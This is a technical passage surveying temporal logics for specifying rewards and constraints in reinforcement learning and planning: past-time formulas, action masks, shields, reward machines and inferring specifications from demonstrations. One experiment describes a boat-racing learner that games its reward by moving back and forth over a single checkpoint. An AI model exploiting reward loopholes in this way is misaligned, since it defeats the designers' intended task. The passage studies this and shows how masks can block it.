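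For the gridworld task, this adds five facts. The number of added facts grows in proportion to the length of the formula, and De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti prove that the translated problem has a solution exactly when the original does. The number of states can still grow exponentially, since five facts can multiply it by 32. But the planner doesn't have to build those states in advance, and a good search may visit only a few of them.

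The program Plan4Past passes the translated problem to an existing planner. A test of its overhead used 322 problems from planning competitions, with each goal g replaced by O g so that the temporal version added no requirements. In all four sets of problems, the running time stayed close to the original planner's, including on the harder problems.

They then compared Plan4Past with two programs that build an explicit automaton for the goal, with a limit of 300 seconds and 4 GB of memory. In one test the planner had to place blocks on each other in a set order, and in another an elevator had to serve every passenger in any order. As the number of conditions increased towards 20, both competitors reached the time limit far earlier than Plan4Past. In the elevator test, this is because an automaton has to distinguish every subset of passengers already served, which for 20 passengers means over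 a million states, while Plan4Past adds 20 facts.

The results were less clear when outcomes were uncertain. Plan4Past roughly matched one competitor on a blocks problem and sometimes beat it. No program solved many instances of a problem about driving with the risk of a flat tyre. The researchers also wrote the goals themselves, choosing patterns that were easy to express in both past and future form, so the tests didn't include rules like the drying rule, where a bit has to switch on and off repeatedly.

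### Forbidding actions instead of rewarding them

All these methods let the agent break a rule and then withhold the reward, which may be too late for a robot that learns by trial and error in the real world. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the monitor to remove actions from the agent's choices. The designer writes one past-time formula for each action, and the agent can take an action only while that action's formula is true.

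In the gridworld, let yellowNorth and redNorth mean that the next tile to the north has that colour. The formula for "north" would be

¬redNorth ∧ ¬(yellowNorth ∧ (¬brown S blue)),

so the robot can never move north into lava, or north onto the charger while wet. With similar formulas for the other directions, and as long as a failed move leaves the robot where it is, the lava rule and the drying rule hold throughout the run. Only "reach a yellow tile" is left for the reward, and a Markovian reward can express that.

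The agent still needs the monitor's memory, because the moves it is allowed to make now depend on whether it is wet. Varricchione and colleagues add the truth values of all the subformulas to the state and prove that an optimal policy for the resulting decision process is optimal among all policies that obey the mask. The agent never takes a forbidden action, even at the start of training, when its policy is still mostly random.

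The proof assumes that the mask has access to every fact in its formulas, and that at least one action is always available. The paper's example of a hot-water tank shows how easily a designer can violate the second assumption. The tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The mask allows "open" only at 93 litres or less, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It allows "close" only after the valve has been open for three seconds. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and the level reaches 95 one second later. The level is then too high for "open" and it is too early for "close", so the agent has no available action unless the designer adds a third one that leaves the valve as it is.

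The designer also had to work out the limit of 93 litres by hand. An older technique, the shield, automates this kind of calculation. The designer writes a future-time rule such as "the level always stays below 100" and provides a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the actions after which the agent can still obey the rule whatever the environment does. In the worst case, this takes doubly exponential time in the length of the rule. Varricchione and colleagues prove that masks can impose any restriction that a shield can, given the same information, but someone has to find the right formulas.

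So the guarantee covers the formulas the designer wrote, which may not be enough to prevent the outcome the designer fears. If the gridworld robot could slip sideways, a mask that only forbids moves aimed at lava would not keep it out. A mask also only removes options, so it can't make the robot reach the charger.

Varricchione and colleagues tested masks on two 5 × 5 grids, with ten training runs for each agent. In the first, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone twice. They compared the masked robot with one that received extra rewards for following the rules. The masked robot learned to complete all the deliveries sooner and earned more reward, probably because it had fewer actions to try. The robot with extra rewards broke the rules a median of 164.5 times.

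In the second test, a boat should sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 whenever it enters a checkpoint in the clockwise direction. An ordinary learner discovered that it could earn points by moving back and forth over one checkpoint, and made no progress around the track. The mask allowed a move west only if the last checkpoint was the eastern or southern one:

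¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east).

With this and three similar formulas, the boat learned to complete its laps correctly. But the formulas practically prescribe the clockwise route, so the experiment shows that a mask can block a loophole its designer already knows about. All four formulas are false until the boat has visited a checkpoint, because of the strong reading of "since", so the mask as written forbids every move unless the boat starts at a checkpoint.

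## Past-time and future-time formulas, and what neither can say

A shield starts from a rule about the future, while a mask uses formulas about the past. Designers often have this choice, because many requirements have a version in each direction. The future-time logic for finite trajectories is LTLf, whose operators mirror the past-time ones:

- X a ("next"): there is a next step and a holds there.
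- a U b ("until"): b holds now or at some later step, and a holds at every step from now until just before it.
- F a ("eventually"): a holds now or at some later step.
- G a ("always"): a holds now and at every later step.

A trajectory satisfies an LTLf formula if the formula is true at step 0, and it satisfies a past-time formula if the formula is true at the last step.

### The same requirement in both directions

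In their 2020 survey, De Giacomo and colleagues compare the two logics on the sentence "we are now at location p23 and have passed through p12":

- past: p23 ∧ O p12
- future: F(p12 ∧ F(p23 ∧ last))

Here "last" abbreviates ¬X true, which is true only at the final step. A past-time formula is evaluated from the end of the trajectory, which is the "now" in the sentence. An LTLf formula is evaluated from step 0, so it has to reach p12 first and then the end.

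The bus-ticket rule, H(takeB → Y(¬takeB S buyT)), changes more. Its LTLf version needs two further operators. "Release", written a R b, means that b holds up to and including the first step at which a holds, or to the end if a never does. The "weak next" N a is like X a but is also true at the last step. The rule becomes

(buyT R ¬takeB) ∧ G(takeB → (buyT ∨ N(buyT R ¬takeB))).

So no ride may occur before the first purchase, and after each ride, no further ride may occur before a new purchase. A ticket bought while boarding counts towards the next ride. The past-time formula expresses the requirement once for all rides, while the LTLf formula has to forbid rides at the start and again after each ride.

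The LTLf formula printed in the survey contains two errors. It has takeB where the first ¬takeB should be, so a passenger would have to board at every step up to the first purchase. It also has X instead of N, so a run can't end with a ride unless the passenger buys another ticket while boarding. Either error alone makes the run "buy, ride" violate the rule. These errors are easy to overlook because the formula is hard to check by eye, though one misprinted formula is weak evidence about a logic.

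For "the robot answered every request", the future-time version is simpler. With a for a request and b for an answer:

- future: G(a → F b)
- past: ¬(¬b S (a ∧ ¬b))

The LTLf formula follows the sentence almost word for word, while the past-time formula is a double negative, meaning "no request has gone unanswered ever since." The two are equivalent on finite trajectories. G(a → F b) fails exactly when some request has no answer at its own step or later. Evaluated at the last step, that condition is ¬b S (a ∧ ¬b), which the past-time formula negates.

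Whether a rule reads better as a past-time or a future-time formula seems to depend on which event it is attached to. The bus rule suits a past-time formula because it is attached to the ride, which depends on an earlier purchase, while the answering rule suits a future-time formula because it is attached to the request, which creates a duty for later.

### Rewards and promises

An agent should be rewarded for what it has already done, and a past-time formula can refer only to that. The formula's value at a given step stays the same however the run continues. Suppose the robot gets requests at steps 1 and 4 and answers at step 3.

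| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | none | request | none | answer | request | none |
| ¬(¬b S (a ∧ ¬b)) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

By contrast, F b has no settled value at step 4 while the run is still going on, because an answer may still come. A designer can avoid this problem by treating every history as a complete run, as *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* does. G(a → F b) then has the values in the last row. LTLf can therefore define rewards too, but each value has to be read as the value the formula would have if the run ended at that step.

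Thiébaux and colleagues, in their 2006 comparison of solvers, grant that past-time LTL gives history-dependent rewards a straightforward meaning, but their own rewriting method uses a future-time logic called $FLTL. Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney (2002) explain in *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* that $ means "the agent receives the reward now" and that "until" is weak, so a U b can hold even if b never happens.

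| Rewarded behaviour | $FLTL | Past-time LTL |
|---|---|---|
| every step at which g holds | G(g → $) | g |
| only the first g | ¬g U (g ∧ $) | g ∧ ¬Y O g |
| every step from the first g onwards | G(g → G $) | O g |
| the first g after each command c | G(c → X(¬g U (g ∧ $))) | g ∧ Y(¬g S c) |

G(g → $) would also be true if the agent received a reward at every step. To rule out unnecessary rewards, the logic assigns rewards to exactly those histories that are rewarded under every allocation that satisfies the formula.

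Some $FLTL formulas don't describe a usable reward. For example, X p → $ requires a reward now if p will hold at the next step. Whether p will hold isn't settled yet, so the planner gives no reward, and it reports an error if p then turns out to be true. G(p → $) ∨ G(¬p → $) requires either a reward at every step where p holds or a reward at every step where it doesn't, without specifying which. Thiébaux and colleagues leave it to the modeller to avoid such formulas, since an exact test for them would be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary $FLTL formula is valid. They acknowledge that past-time LTL automatically keeps rewards independent of the future.

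Their argument for $FLTL is that people sometimes think about rewards in the other direction. Giving children a strawberry dessert because they have been good all day fits the past. Promising them a movie if they tidy their room fits the future. If the movie is due on the next evening after the tidying, the two versions of the promise are

- $FLTL: G(tidy → X(¬evening U (evening ∧ $)))
- past: evening ∧ Y(¬evening S tidy)

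Both formulas specify the same rewards. The $FLTL formula starts with the tidying, as the parent's promise does, whereas the past-time formula describes the evening when the parent has to check whether a movie is due.

Thiébaux and colleagues also suggest, as future work, using $FLTL to describe vaguer promises, such as a promise of the dessert or the movie some time next week before it rains. Their method excludes formulas that leave the reward undetermined. A past-time formula can't leave such choices open, because it is either true or false of each history.

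### Equal power, unequal length

Past-time LTL and LTLf can define the same sets of finite trajectories. De Giacomo and colleagues prove this using first-order logic, which can express statements such as "there is a step x before step y at which p holds". Formulas of both logics translate easily into first-order logic, and by a known theorem, LTLf can express every first-order statement about finite sequences. We can turn such a statement into a past-time formula by reversing every "before", translating the result into LTLf, and then replacing "next" with Y and "until" with S. This replacement undoes the first reversal, so the formula is equivalent to the original statement.

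Replacing the operators without the first reversal changes the meaning. In the survey's example, "the battery is charged and you will eventually use the notebook" would become "the battery is charged and you have used the notebook".

Correct translations between past-time and future-time formulas can be extremely long. Translating through first-order logic can produce formulas whose length exceeds any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Translating through finite-state machines gives a better upper bound, but it is still triply exponential, roughly 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) for a formula of length n. For n = 3, that is about 10⁷⁷. In 2020 this was the best known bound in both directions, and De Giacomo and colleagues did not know whether it was tight.

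Some formulas grow exponentially when translated between past-time and future-time logic, in either direction. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 paper by Artale and colleagues for this result. Such a gap can arise, for example, with a control panel that has n switches and a lamp. Whenever all the switches are set as they were at step 0, the lamp must also be as it was at step 0.

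In past-time LTL, O(¬Y true ∧ p) is true exactly when p was true at step 0. A formula can therefore compare each of n switches with its original setting, and its length grows only linearly with n.

Suppose an LTLf formula ψ of length s expresses the same rule. G ψ then applies the rule from every step onwards, so any two steps with the same switch settings must have the same lamp value. There are 2ⁿ settings, and 2^(2ⁿ) ways to assign a lamp value to each. Take a run that goes through all the settings with one assignment and then repeats them. If a machine that accepts exactly the runs satisfying G ψ could be in the same state halfway through two such runs with different assignments, it would also accept the first half of one followed by the second half of the other, which breaks the rule. So the machine needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, even if it is nondeterministic. But every LTLf formula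 has a nondeterministic machine whose number of states is at most exponential in the formula's length, so s must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ.

Reversing time gives the opposite result. If the rule compares every step with the final step, a short LTLf formula expresses it, but every past-time formula for it is exponentially long.

In 2026, Borelli and colleagues found a translation that produces much shorter formulas for chains of reset automata in which each automaton reads only the input and the state of the automaton just before it. The length of the resulting past-time formula is at most quadratic in the chain's size. To use this translation on an LTLf formula, one would first have to build such a chain, and they leave open whether one exists for every set of trajectories that LTLf can define.

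### Tasks that never end

A robot that patrols indefinitely has no last step at which to judge a past-time formula. The designer can instead require the formula to be true at every step. For example,

¬red ∧ (yellow → ¬(¬brown S blue))

then means that the robot never touches lava and never charges while wet. This is a safety property, which says that something bad never happens. If the robot violates it, there is a first step at which it does so.

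No finite history can violate or guarantee the requirement "the robot charges infinitely often". However long the robot has gone without charging, it could still charge infinitely often afterwards, and it could also stop charging at any time. A past-time formula is true or false of one finite history, so expressing this requirement takes something outside the formula.

PPLTL+, the logic that Aminof and colleagues introduced, adds a quantifier in front of a past-time formula φ:

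| Formula | Histories of which φ must be true | Gridworld example |
|---|---|---|
| ∀φ | all of them | the robot never charges while wet |
| ∃φ | at least one | the robot charges at some time |
| ∀∃φ | infinitely many | the robot charges again and again |
| ∃∀φ | all from some point on | the robot eventually stays out of the water for good |

Designers can combine such formulas with "and", "or" and "not". The choice of quantifier changes what the answering rule requires. Let φ be ¬(¬b S (a ∧ ¬b)), which holds when no request is open. Then ∀φ requires the robot to answer every request at the step it arrives, while ∀∃φ requires only that infinitely many steps have no open request. On infinite runs, ∀∃φ is equivalent to G(a → F b), since an unanswered request would stay open forever.

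PPLTL+ can express the same properties of infinite runs as ordinary LTL with future operators. Aminof and colleagues also study synthesis, where an algorithm looks for a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. In the worst case, synthesis takes singly exponential time for PPLTL+ and doubly exponential time for LTL.

De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, apply the logic to Markov decision processes. They look for a strategy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Their method builds a monitor for each past-time formula and adapts it to the quantifier:

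- For ∃φ, the monitor stays in a success state once φ has been true.
- For ∀φ, it stays in a failure state once φ has been false.
- For ∀∃φ, it needs no change, and the run succeeds if φ is true infinitely often.
- For ∃∀φ, it has to guess a step after which φ will always be true.

The guess does no harm in an MDP. With probability 1, the run eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves, and the strategy can wait until then to guess. After combining the monitors with the MDP, the method finds the sets of states in which the agent can stay forever while satisfying the formula. It then maximises the probability of reaching one of them.

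For example, suppose a robot must visit two charging points infinitely often without ever touching lava, and each crossing of the only path between them carries a 1% risk of slipping into lava. The probability of surviving n crossings is 0.99ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. The robot therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0, although it would probably complete the first few rounds.

The 2025 paper is purely theoretical and leaves implementation to future work. Its objective sets no deadlines, so a robot that charges once every million steps satisfies "infinitely often" just as well as one that charges every ten.

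### Guards on the past and promises about the future

Discounted rewards can give the agent a reason to hurry. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2024) combines them with conditions on the past and the future. A guard is a condition on the history that must be true for the agent to take an action and collect its reward. A promise is a condition on the rest of the run that the agent accepts in return for a reward. If the agent breaks a promise, it gets the worst possible payoff regardless of what it has earned.

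Their example is a robot that moves between a clean and a dirty laboratory. The guard ¬dirty S clean lets it earn a reward in the dirty lab if it has been in the clean lab and has not visited the dirty one since. Whenever it passes through the dirty area, it promises to stay out of the clean lab until it has gone through decontamination. Hahn and colleagues note that a guard at the entrance to the clean lab could replace this promise. Such a guard would have the same form as the drying rule, with decontamination in place of the brown tile.

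The robot must also visit both labs infinitely often, and no guard could replace that requirement. One door of the clean lab has a device that the robot must disable the first time it goes through. Success opens a shorter route, but failure puts the robot out of action. If the risk is small, a robot that maximizes only discounted reward will try the door, while one that must maximize the probability of meeting the requirement will take the longer, safe route.

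Promises without deadlines can leave the agent with no best strategy. In another of the paper's examples, the agent chooses a or b at each step, earns 1 for a and 0 for b, and promises to choose b infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing a forever would earn 10 but break the promise. Choosing a for the first 50 steps and b from then on keeps the promise and earns about 9.95, and waiting another 50 steps before switching earns more. Every strategy that keeps the promise earns less than 10, and another always comes closer. If the rule were "at least one b in any ten consecutive steps", which a past-time formula can express, the best strategy would be to choose b at every tenth step, for a return of about 9.41.

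Checking a future-time formula can take a lot of memory. Hahn and colleagues built automata for 10,000 random future-time formulas, finishing 99.47% of them within ten minutes each. The largest automaton had about 25 million states before simplification and 60 after. Random formulas may not resemble the ones designers would write, so these figures mainly show how much the size can vary.

### An even number of presses

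Suppose a push-button turns a light on and off, the light starts off, and the robot can't see the light. To leave the light off, the robot must press the button an even number of times. Neither past-time LTL nor LTLf can express this condition for runs of every length.

A monitor for this rule needs a bit that flips at every press. The bits for O, H and S can only switch on, switch off or stay as they are. Suppose the robot presses the button at every step, so the labels never change. Once the parts of a formula have stopped changing, any bit for O, H or S that depends on them has stopped too, and a bit for Y stops one step later. A formula with n Ys therefore has the same truth value at steps n and n + 1. But the robot has pressed the button n + 1 times at step n and n + 2 times at step n + 1, and only one of these numbers is even.

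More generally, both logics can express only star-free languages, and cascades of reset automata can recognise only these languages too. "An even number of presses" isn't star-free. Borelli and colleagues also cite a result that cascades can recognise every regular language, meaning every language a finite-state machine can recognise, if their automata may permute their states, as a flipping bit does.

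A past-time formula can still express counts up to a fixed limit, such as "exactly two presses" or "two, four or six presses". If all runs have the same length, a formula can list every allowed number of presses, although longer runs require a longer list.

PLDLf, the second logic in the survey by De Giacomo and colleagues, removes the limit by adding regular expressions. A formula ⟪ρ⟫φ means that, going backwards from the present, a stretch of steps that matches the expression ρ leads to a step at which φ holds. In these expressions, a semicolon means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "any number of times, including none". The light is off if

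⟪(¬press + (press; ¬press*; press))*⟫ start,

where "start" is true only at step 0. The expression divides the history into single steps without a press and stretches that begin and end with one, so the presses always come in pairs. As the survey defines the logic, the expression covers the steps from the present back to step 1, so it would miss a press at step 0.

PLDLf can define every regular language, and its monitors are still at most exponentially large in the length of the formula. Its regular expressions can also be convenient for properties that past-time LTL could express. The survey illustrates PLDLf with one such property, the rule that before a cargo ship departs, a crane must have alternated between grabbing and unloading containers. Past-time LTL could express this rule because strict alternation is star-free.

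### Writing the machine by hand

The designer can also skip the formula and write a reward machine. Hahn and colleagues define one as a finite set of memory states with a starting state, a rule for moving between them as new labels arrive, and a reward for each move. For the light, two memory states are enough:

| Memory before the step | Press | No press |
|---|---|---|
| even | go to odd, reward 0 | stay in even, reward 1 |
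| odd | go to even, reward 1 | stay in odd, reward 0 |

This machine gives a reward at every step when the light is off. It can be combined with an MDP in the same way as the monitor of a past-time formula, so the same solution methods apply. A reward machine can also give a different reward for every move, whereas a single formula can only be true or false.

The disadvantage of a reward machine is that the designer has to do the work that regression does for a formula. The gridworld task needs five memory states and five colours, so the designer would have to fill in 25 table entries correctly. Adding a requirement to a formula takes one "and", but adding it to a reward machine can change the whole table.

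A machine with finite memory cannot keep a count that may grow without limit. If a robot may pick up any number of parcels and must deliver all of them, the machine needs a different memory state for each possible number of undelivered parcels. In 2025 researchers introduced pushdown reward machines, which add a stack to the finite memory. The machine can add a token to the stack at each pickup and remove one at each delivery, so an empty stack means that the robot has delivered every parcel it picked up.

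One stack isn't enough for every kind of counting. For example, it can't check whether the robot has delivered equal numbers of red, green and blue parcels in any order. An unbounded stack also makes the number of combined states infinite, so a planner can't list them all. In practice, a physical limit may make the stack unnecessary. If the robot can carry at most ten parcels, an ordinary reward machine with eleven memory states can keep count.

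## Inferring a formula from demonstrations

Writing a formula or a reward machine by hand requires stating the task exactly. Many people can't do that but can perform the task, so researchers have tried to infer formulas from behaviour. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists learning from examples as one of the two main ways to obtain a temporal-logic specification for a robot. The other is for a person to enter it, either as a formula or in an easier form, such as structured English, that a program can translate.

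Inverse reinforcement learning infers a numerical reward from behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues adapted it to infer a specification instead. Their method takes a model of how actions change the state, a few demonstrations of equal length and a list of candidate formulas, and returns the most probable candidate. Nobody has to label the demonstrations as good or bad, and some may be failed attempts.

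### Better than random

A formula is a likely explanation if demonstrators satisfy it far more often than random actions would. Five demonstrations that avoid lava are weak evidence of a rule against lava if most random walks avoid it too. But if random walks hardly ever reach a charger, five demonstrations that do are strong evidence of a wish to charge.

The method therefore compares two rates for each formula φ:

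- The success rate p is the probability that the demonstrator satisfies φ. If k of n demonstrations satisfy it, the estimate is k/n.
- The random rate r is the probability that an agent satisfies φ if it picks every action uniformly at random, on the same map and for the same number of steps.

Turning these rates into a likelihood requires a model of the demonstrator. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the probability distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond the known facts. Here those facts are the dynamics and the success rate. If q(ξ) is the probability that random actions produce the trajectory ξ, the resulting model is

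Pr(ξ | φ) = q(ξ) × p/r if ξ satisfies φ, and q(ξ) × (1 − p)/(1 − r) if it doesn't.

The model multiplies the probability of every acceptable trajectory by p/r. These trajectories have total probability r under random actions, so the model gives them the intended total of r × p/r = p.

For n independent demonstrations, one multiplies these probabilities. The factors q(ξ) are the same for every formula and cancel out of any comparison, which leaves

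(p/r)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − r))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Since k = pn, this equals exp(n × D(p‖r)), where

D(p‖r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart.

The divergence also grows when demonstrators satisfy a formula less often than chance. If random actions satisfy φ 90% of the time and no demonstration does, φ gets the same value as its negation, which all the demonstrations satisfy. To rule this out, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is at least as good as random:

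score(φ) = exp(n × D(p‖r)) if p ≥ r, and 0 otherwise.

All candidates that pass this test are assumed to be equally probable in advance, so the one with the highest score is the most probable explanation.

Here are three candidates and five demonstrations.

| Candidate | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 10% | 10⁵ = 100,000 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 50% | 2⁵ = 32 |
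| C | 4 of 5 | 10% | 8⁴ × 2/9 ≈ 910 |

A and B both fit every demonstration, but A is 3,125 times as likely as B. C is also more likely than B, even though one demonstration violates it. A method that accepted only formulas true of every demonstration would have rejected C because of one mistake.

### Why narrow formulas win

The factor of 3,125 arises only because random actions satisfy A a fifth as often as B. Suppose A implies B. If the demonstrator wanted only B, each demonstration would have a one in five chance of also satisfying A under the model. The probability that all five would do so is (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

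That inference is sensible, but among formulas that are true of the same demonstrations, the narrowest always scores highest. Suppose a robot makes 20 moves in four possible directions, and no move fails. Each particular run then has probability 1/4²⁰ under random actions. If the five demonstrations are all different, the specification that contains only them has a random rate of 5/4²⁰ and a score of about 5 × 10⁵⁶. No other set of runs scores higher. This specification would be useless as a reward, because the robot could earn it only by copying one of the five runs move for move.

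Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this by restricting the candidates with a small grammar. Each formula is H or O followed by either a single condition or an "if … then" between two conditions. A condition is a colour or its negation, two of these joined by "and", or two joined by "since". Removing formulas that no run could satisfy left 930 candidates. None of these can refer to coordinates, and none can count steps because the grammar lacks Y, so a candidate that is true of five demonstrations is usually true of many other runs. How the result generalises therefore depends largely on the grammar, and a different grammar could lead to a different answer from the same demonstrations.

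The grammar as printed doesn't allow "once" (O) inside an "if … then", so it can't produce the usual version of the drying rule, which contains O blue. But it can produce H((¬brown S blue) → ¬yellow), a rearrangement of the version that describes the wet robot.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) similarly favour narrowness when inferring forbidden states, actions and features. They choose the constraint that rules out the most expected behaviour without ruling out any demonstration. However, they compare the demonstrator with someone pursuing a known goal, such as reaching a place quickly, rather than someone acting at random. If lava lies far from any sensible route, avoiding it is little evidence of a rule under their method, but it could count for a lot under a comparison with random walks if those often end up there.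 Their method is also less forgiving, because a single demonstration that breaks a constraint excludes it.

### Searching by implication

Checking a formula against five demonstrations takes almost no time. Calculating its random rate is harder, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the acceptable runs. In general, this is as hard as counting the solutions of a propositional formula, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The search is therefore designed to calculate as few random rates as possible.

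It relies on the order of implication. If φ implies ψ, every run that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, so ψ has at least as high a random rate. If both are also true of the same demonstrations, they have the same success rate. For a fixed success rate, the score falls as the random rate rises, so φ scores at least as high as ψ and the search can skip ψ. (Lemma 2 in the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its proof and the theorem that depends on it have the right direction.)

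The algorithm places the candidates in a graph, with arrows from each formula to the next weaker ones. It starts at "false", which implies everything, and moves towards "true", which everything implies. For each formula it does the following:

1. Count the demonstrations that satisfy the formula.
2. Skip the formula if a direct predecessor has the same count. Because the predecessor implies it, the same count means the same demonstrations.
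3. Otherwise calculate the random rate and the score, and keep the formula if it is the best so far.

For example, "never touch water" (H ¬blue) implies the drying rule, which implies "true". Suppose the agent stays out of the water in three of the five demonstrations, and gets wet but dries off before charging in the other two. Then three demonstrations satisfy "never touch water", and all five satisfy the drying rule and "true". In this chain, the search calculates random rates for "never touch water" and the drying rule but skips "true".

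If those random rates are 5% and 10%, "never touch water" scores about 306 and the drying rule scores 100,000. But if the robot had stayed dry in all five demonstrations, "never touch water" would have scored 20⁵, or 3.2 million, and the robot would have inferred that water is forbidden. With these rates, one demonstration in which the robot gets wet and dries off would be enough to put the drying rule first.

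### The experiment

In the experiment, the robot already had the formula H ¬red ∧ O yellow, which means "never touch lava and reach a charger". A person gave it five demonstrations to convey the missing drying rule. Each candidate was a conjunction of the known formula and one of the 930 formulas from the grammar.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues computed exact random rates by encoding the map, the colours and each formula in a binary decision diagram, a compressed form of a tree of yes-or-no decisions. Each calculation took 0.4 seconds on average. The search needed 172 random rates, about 18% of the number of candidates, and returned the drying rule in about 95 seconds. They had worked out the implications between formulas with a separate program, which they describe as potentially slow, but the robot could reuse those implications on other maps because they don't depend on the dynamics.

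This shows that the method can work and that the search saves a lot of calculation, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the method works. The experiment used one map, one target rule and one set of five demonstrations, and the colours already marked everything relevant to the task. The correct formula was also among the candidates. If it hadn't been, the method would still have returned the highest-scoring candidate, which might also have fitted all five demonstrations. The experiment didn't vary the demonstrations to see when a different formula would score highest.

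### Into the lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast this with a learned Markovian reward. They removed the water and drying tiles from the map, leaving the task "charge and avoid lava", and used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward based on three features: red, yellow and "is wet". With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot that maximised this reward avoided the lava and charged. They then removed the charging tile at the top left but kept the reward and discount factor. On the new map, the path with the highest return went through lava.

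A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose charging gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, and stepping on lava carries a penalty of 1. A charger three safe steps away gives a return of 10 × 0.69³, or about 3.29. If someone removes that charger, the robot might have to choose between another one three steps away, with lava on the first step, and a safe detour of seven steps. The lava route returns about 2.60 and the detour about 0.74, so the robot crosses the lava despite the penalty.

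A specification with H ¬red gives no reward to any run that touches lava, however the map changes. But the comparison is uneven, because a person supplied H ¬red by hand, whereas the lava penalty was learned from demonstrations. A larger penalty would also solve the problem in the made-up example. The robot can charge no sooner than one step after touching lava, so any penalty above 6.9 would make every lava route worse than doing nothing. The paper's example therefore shows that a penalty learned from demonstrations on one map can be too small for another map, but it doesn't show that every Markovian reward would fail at this task.

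### Separating bad luck from bad choices

The original model has a flaw when moves can fail at random. It raises the probability of every successful run by the same factor, including runs that succeeded by luck, as if the demonstrator could influence chance.

Suppose action a succeeds with probability 0.9 and action b with probability 0.1, so random choice succeeds half the time. A demonstrator who succeeds 80% of the time must choose action a with probability 0.875. The original model instead assigns a probability of 0.74 to choosing action a, and success rates of 97% to action a and 31% to action b. It also assigns a probability of 0.02 to choosing action a and failing, when the correct figure is 0.0875.

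Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia fixed this in 2019 with the principle of maximum *causal* entropy, under which a choice may depend on what has already happened but not on how later chance events turn out. Their model gives each history h a value V and each possible action a value Q:

Q(h, a) = the average of V over the histories that can follow if the agent takes action a

V(h) = ln Σ exp(Q(h, a)), summed over all actions a

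At the end of a run, V equals the "rationality coefficient" θ if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of choosing action a after history h is exp(Q(h, a) − V(h)). The agent acts at random if θ is 0 and comes closer to the best policy as θ grows. A binary search finds the θ at which the agent's success rate matches the demonstrator's. In the example with two actions, θ is about 2.4.

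Because the model treats choices and chance separately, a failed attempt can reveal what the demonstrator wanted. In one test, the only demonstration showed a robot heading for a yellow tile and trying to avoid the red ones, but wind spoiled the attempt. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia assumed a success rate of 0.9. Under their model, the full task, "reach yellow and avoid red", was more than three times as likely as either half of it, or as no task. Under the original model, the full task was the least likely of these explanations, because a failed run has the factor 0.1/(1 − r), where r is the probability that random actions satisfy the specification. This factor is smallest for the full task, which random actions satisfy least often.

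Another test used six demonstrations on an 8 × 8 grid, where each move had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping to the left. The robot had ten steps to charge without touching lava or breaking the drying rule. One demonstration failed because the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. The table shows the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under each combination of requirements, compared with random actions.

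| Requirements | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| charge, avoid lava, drying rule | 27 |
| charge, drying rule | 15 |
| charge | 5 |
| charge, avoid lava | 4 |
| none | 0 |
| avoid lava, drying rule | −2 |
| drying rule | −10 |
| avoid lava | −22 |

The top two rows differ by 12, so the full task is about 160,000 times as likely as the task without the lava rule. Under the original score, a formula with p ≥ r never scores lower than "no requirement". Here three combinations do, because the new model evaluates every decision in a run and not just whether the run satisfies the formula. Someone who cared only about avoiding lava would have moved differently from these demonstrators. For the same reason, a narrower formula no longer always scores higher. "Charge and avoid lava" is narrower than "charge" but scores slightly lower.

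The drawback is that the search by implication no longer applies, because it depends on narrower formulas being preferred. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared only these eight combinations and left open how to find good candidates. They also considered good prior probabilities for formulas essential for the method to work with only one or two demonstrations.

### Searching without a fixed list

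*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems by searching over finite-state machines of any size. It scores each machine by adding the machine's size to the "surprise" of the demonstrations, which is minus the logarithm of their probability under the causal model, and lower scores are better. The size term limits the preference for narrowness, because a machine that accepts only the demonstrations has to store them, which makes it large.

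The number of possible machines is infinite, so the search uses the demonstrations to decide what to try next. In one demonstration, the robot slips into the water, visits a brown tile and only then heads for the charger. Suppose the current guess is "charge and avoid lava". Under that guess, the detour to the brown tile is surprising, because the robot could have gone straight to the charger. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

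1. Find a point where the demonstrator turned down an option that looks attractive under the current guess.
2. Take a run that uses this option, such as the direct route to the charger, and mark it as unacceptable.
3. Look for small machines that agree with all the labels so far, and pick one as the next guess.

The algorithm can also mark a run as acceptable if that would make the demonstrator's choices look less risky. These labels are guesses, so the search sometimes returns to an earlier set and continues from there.

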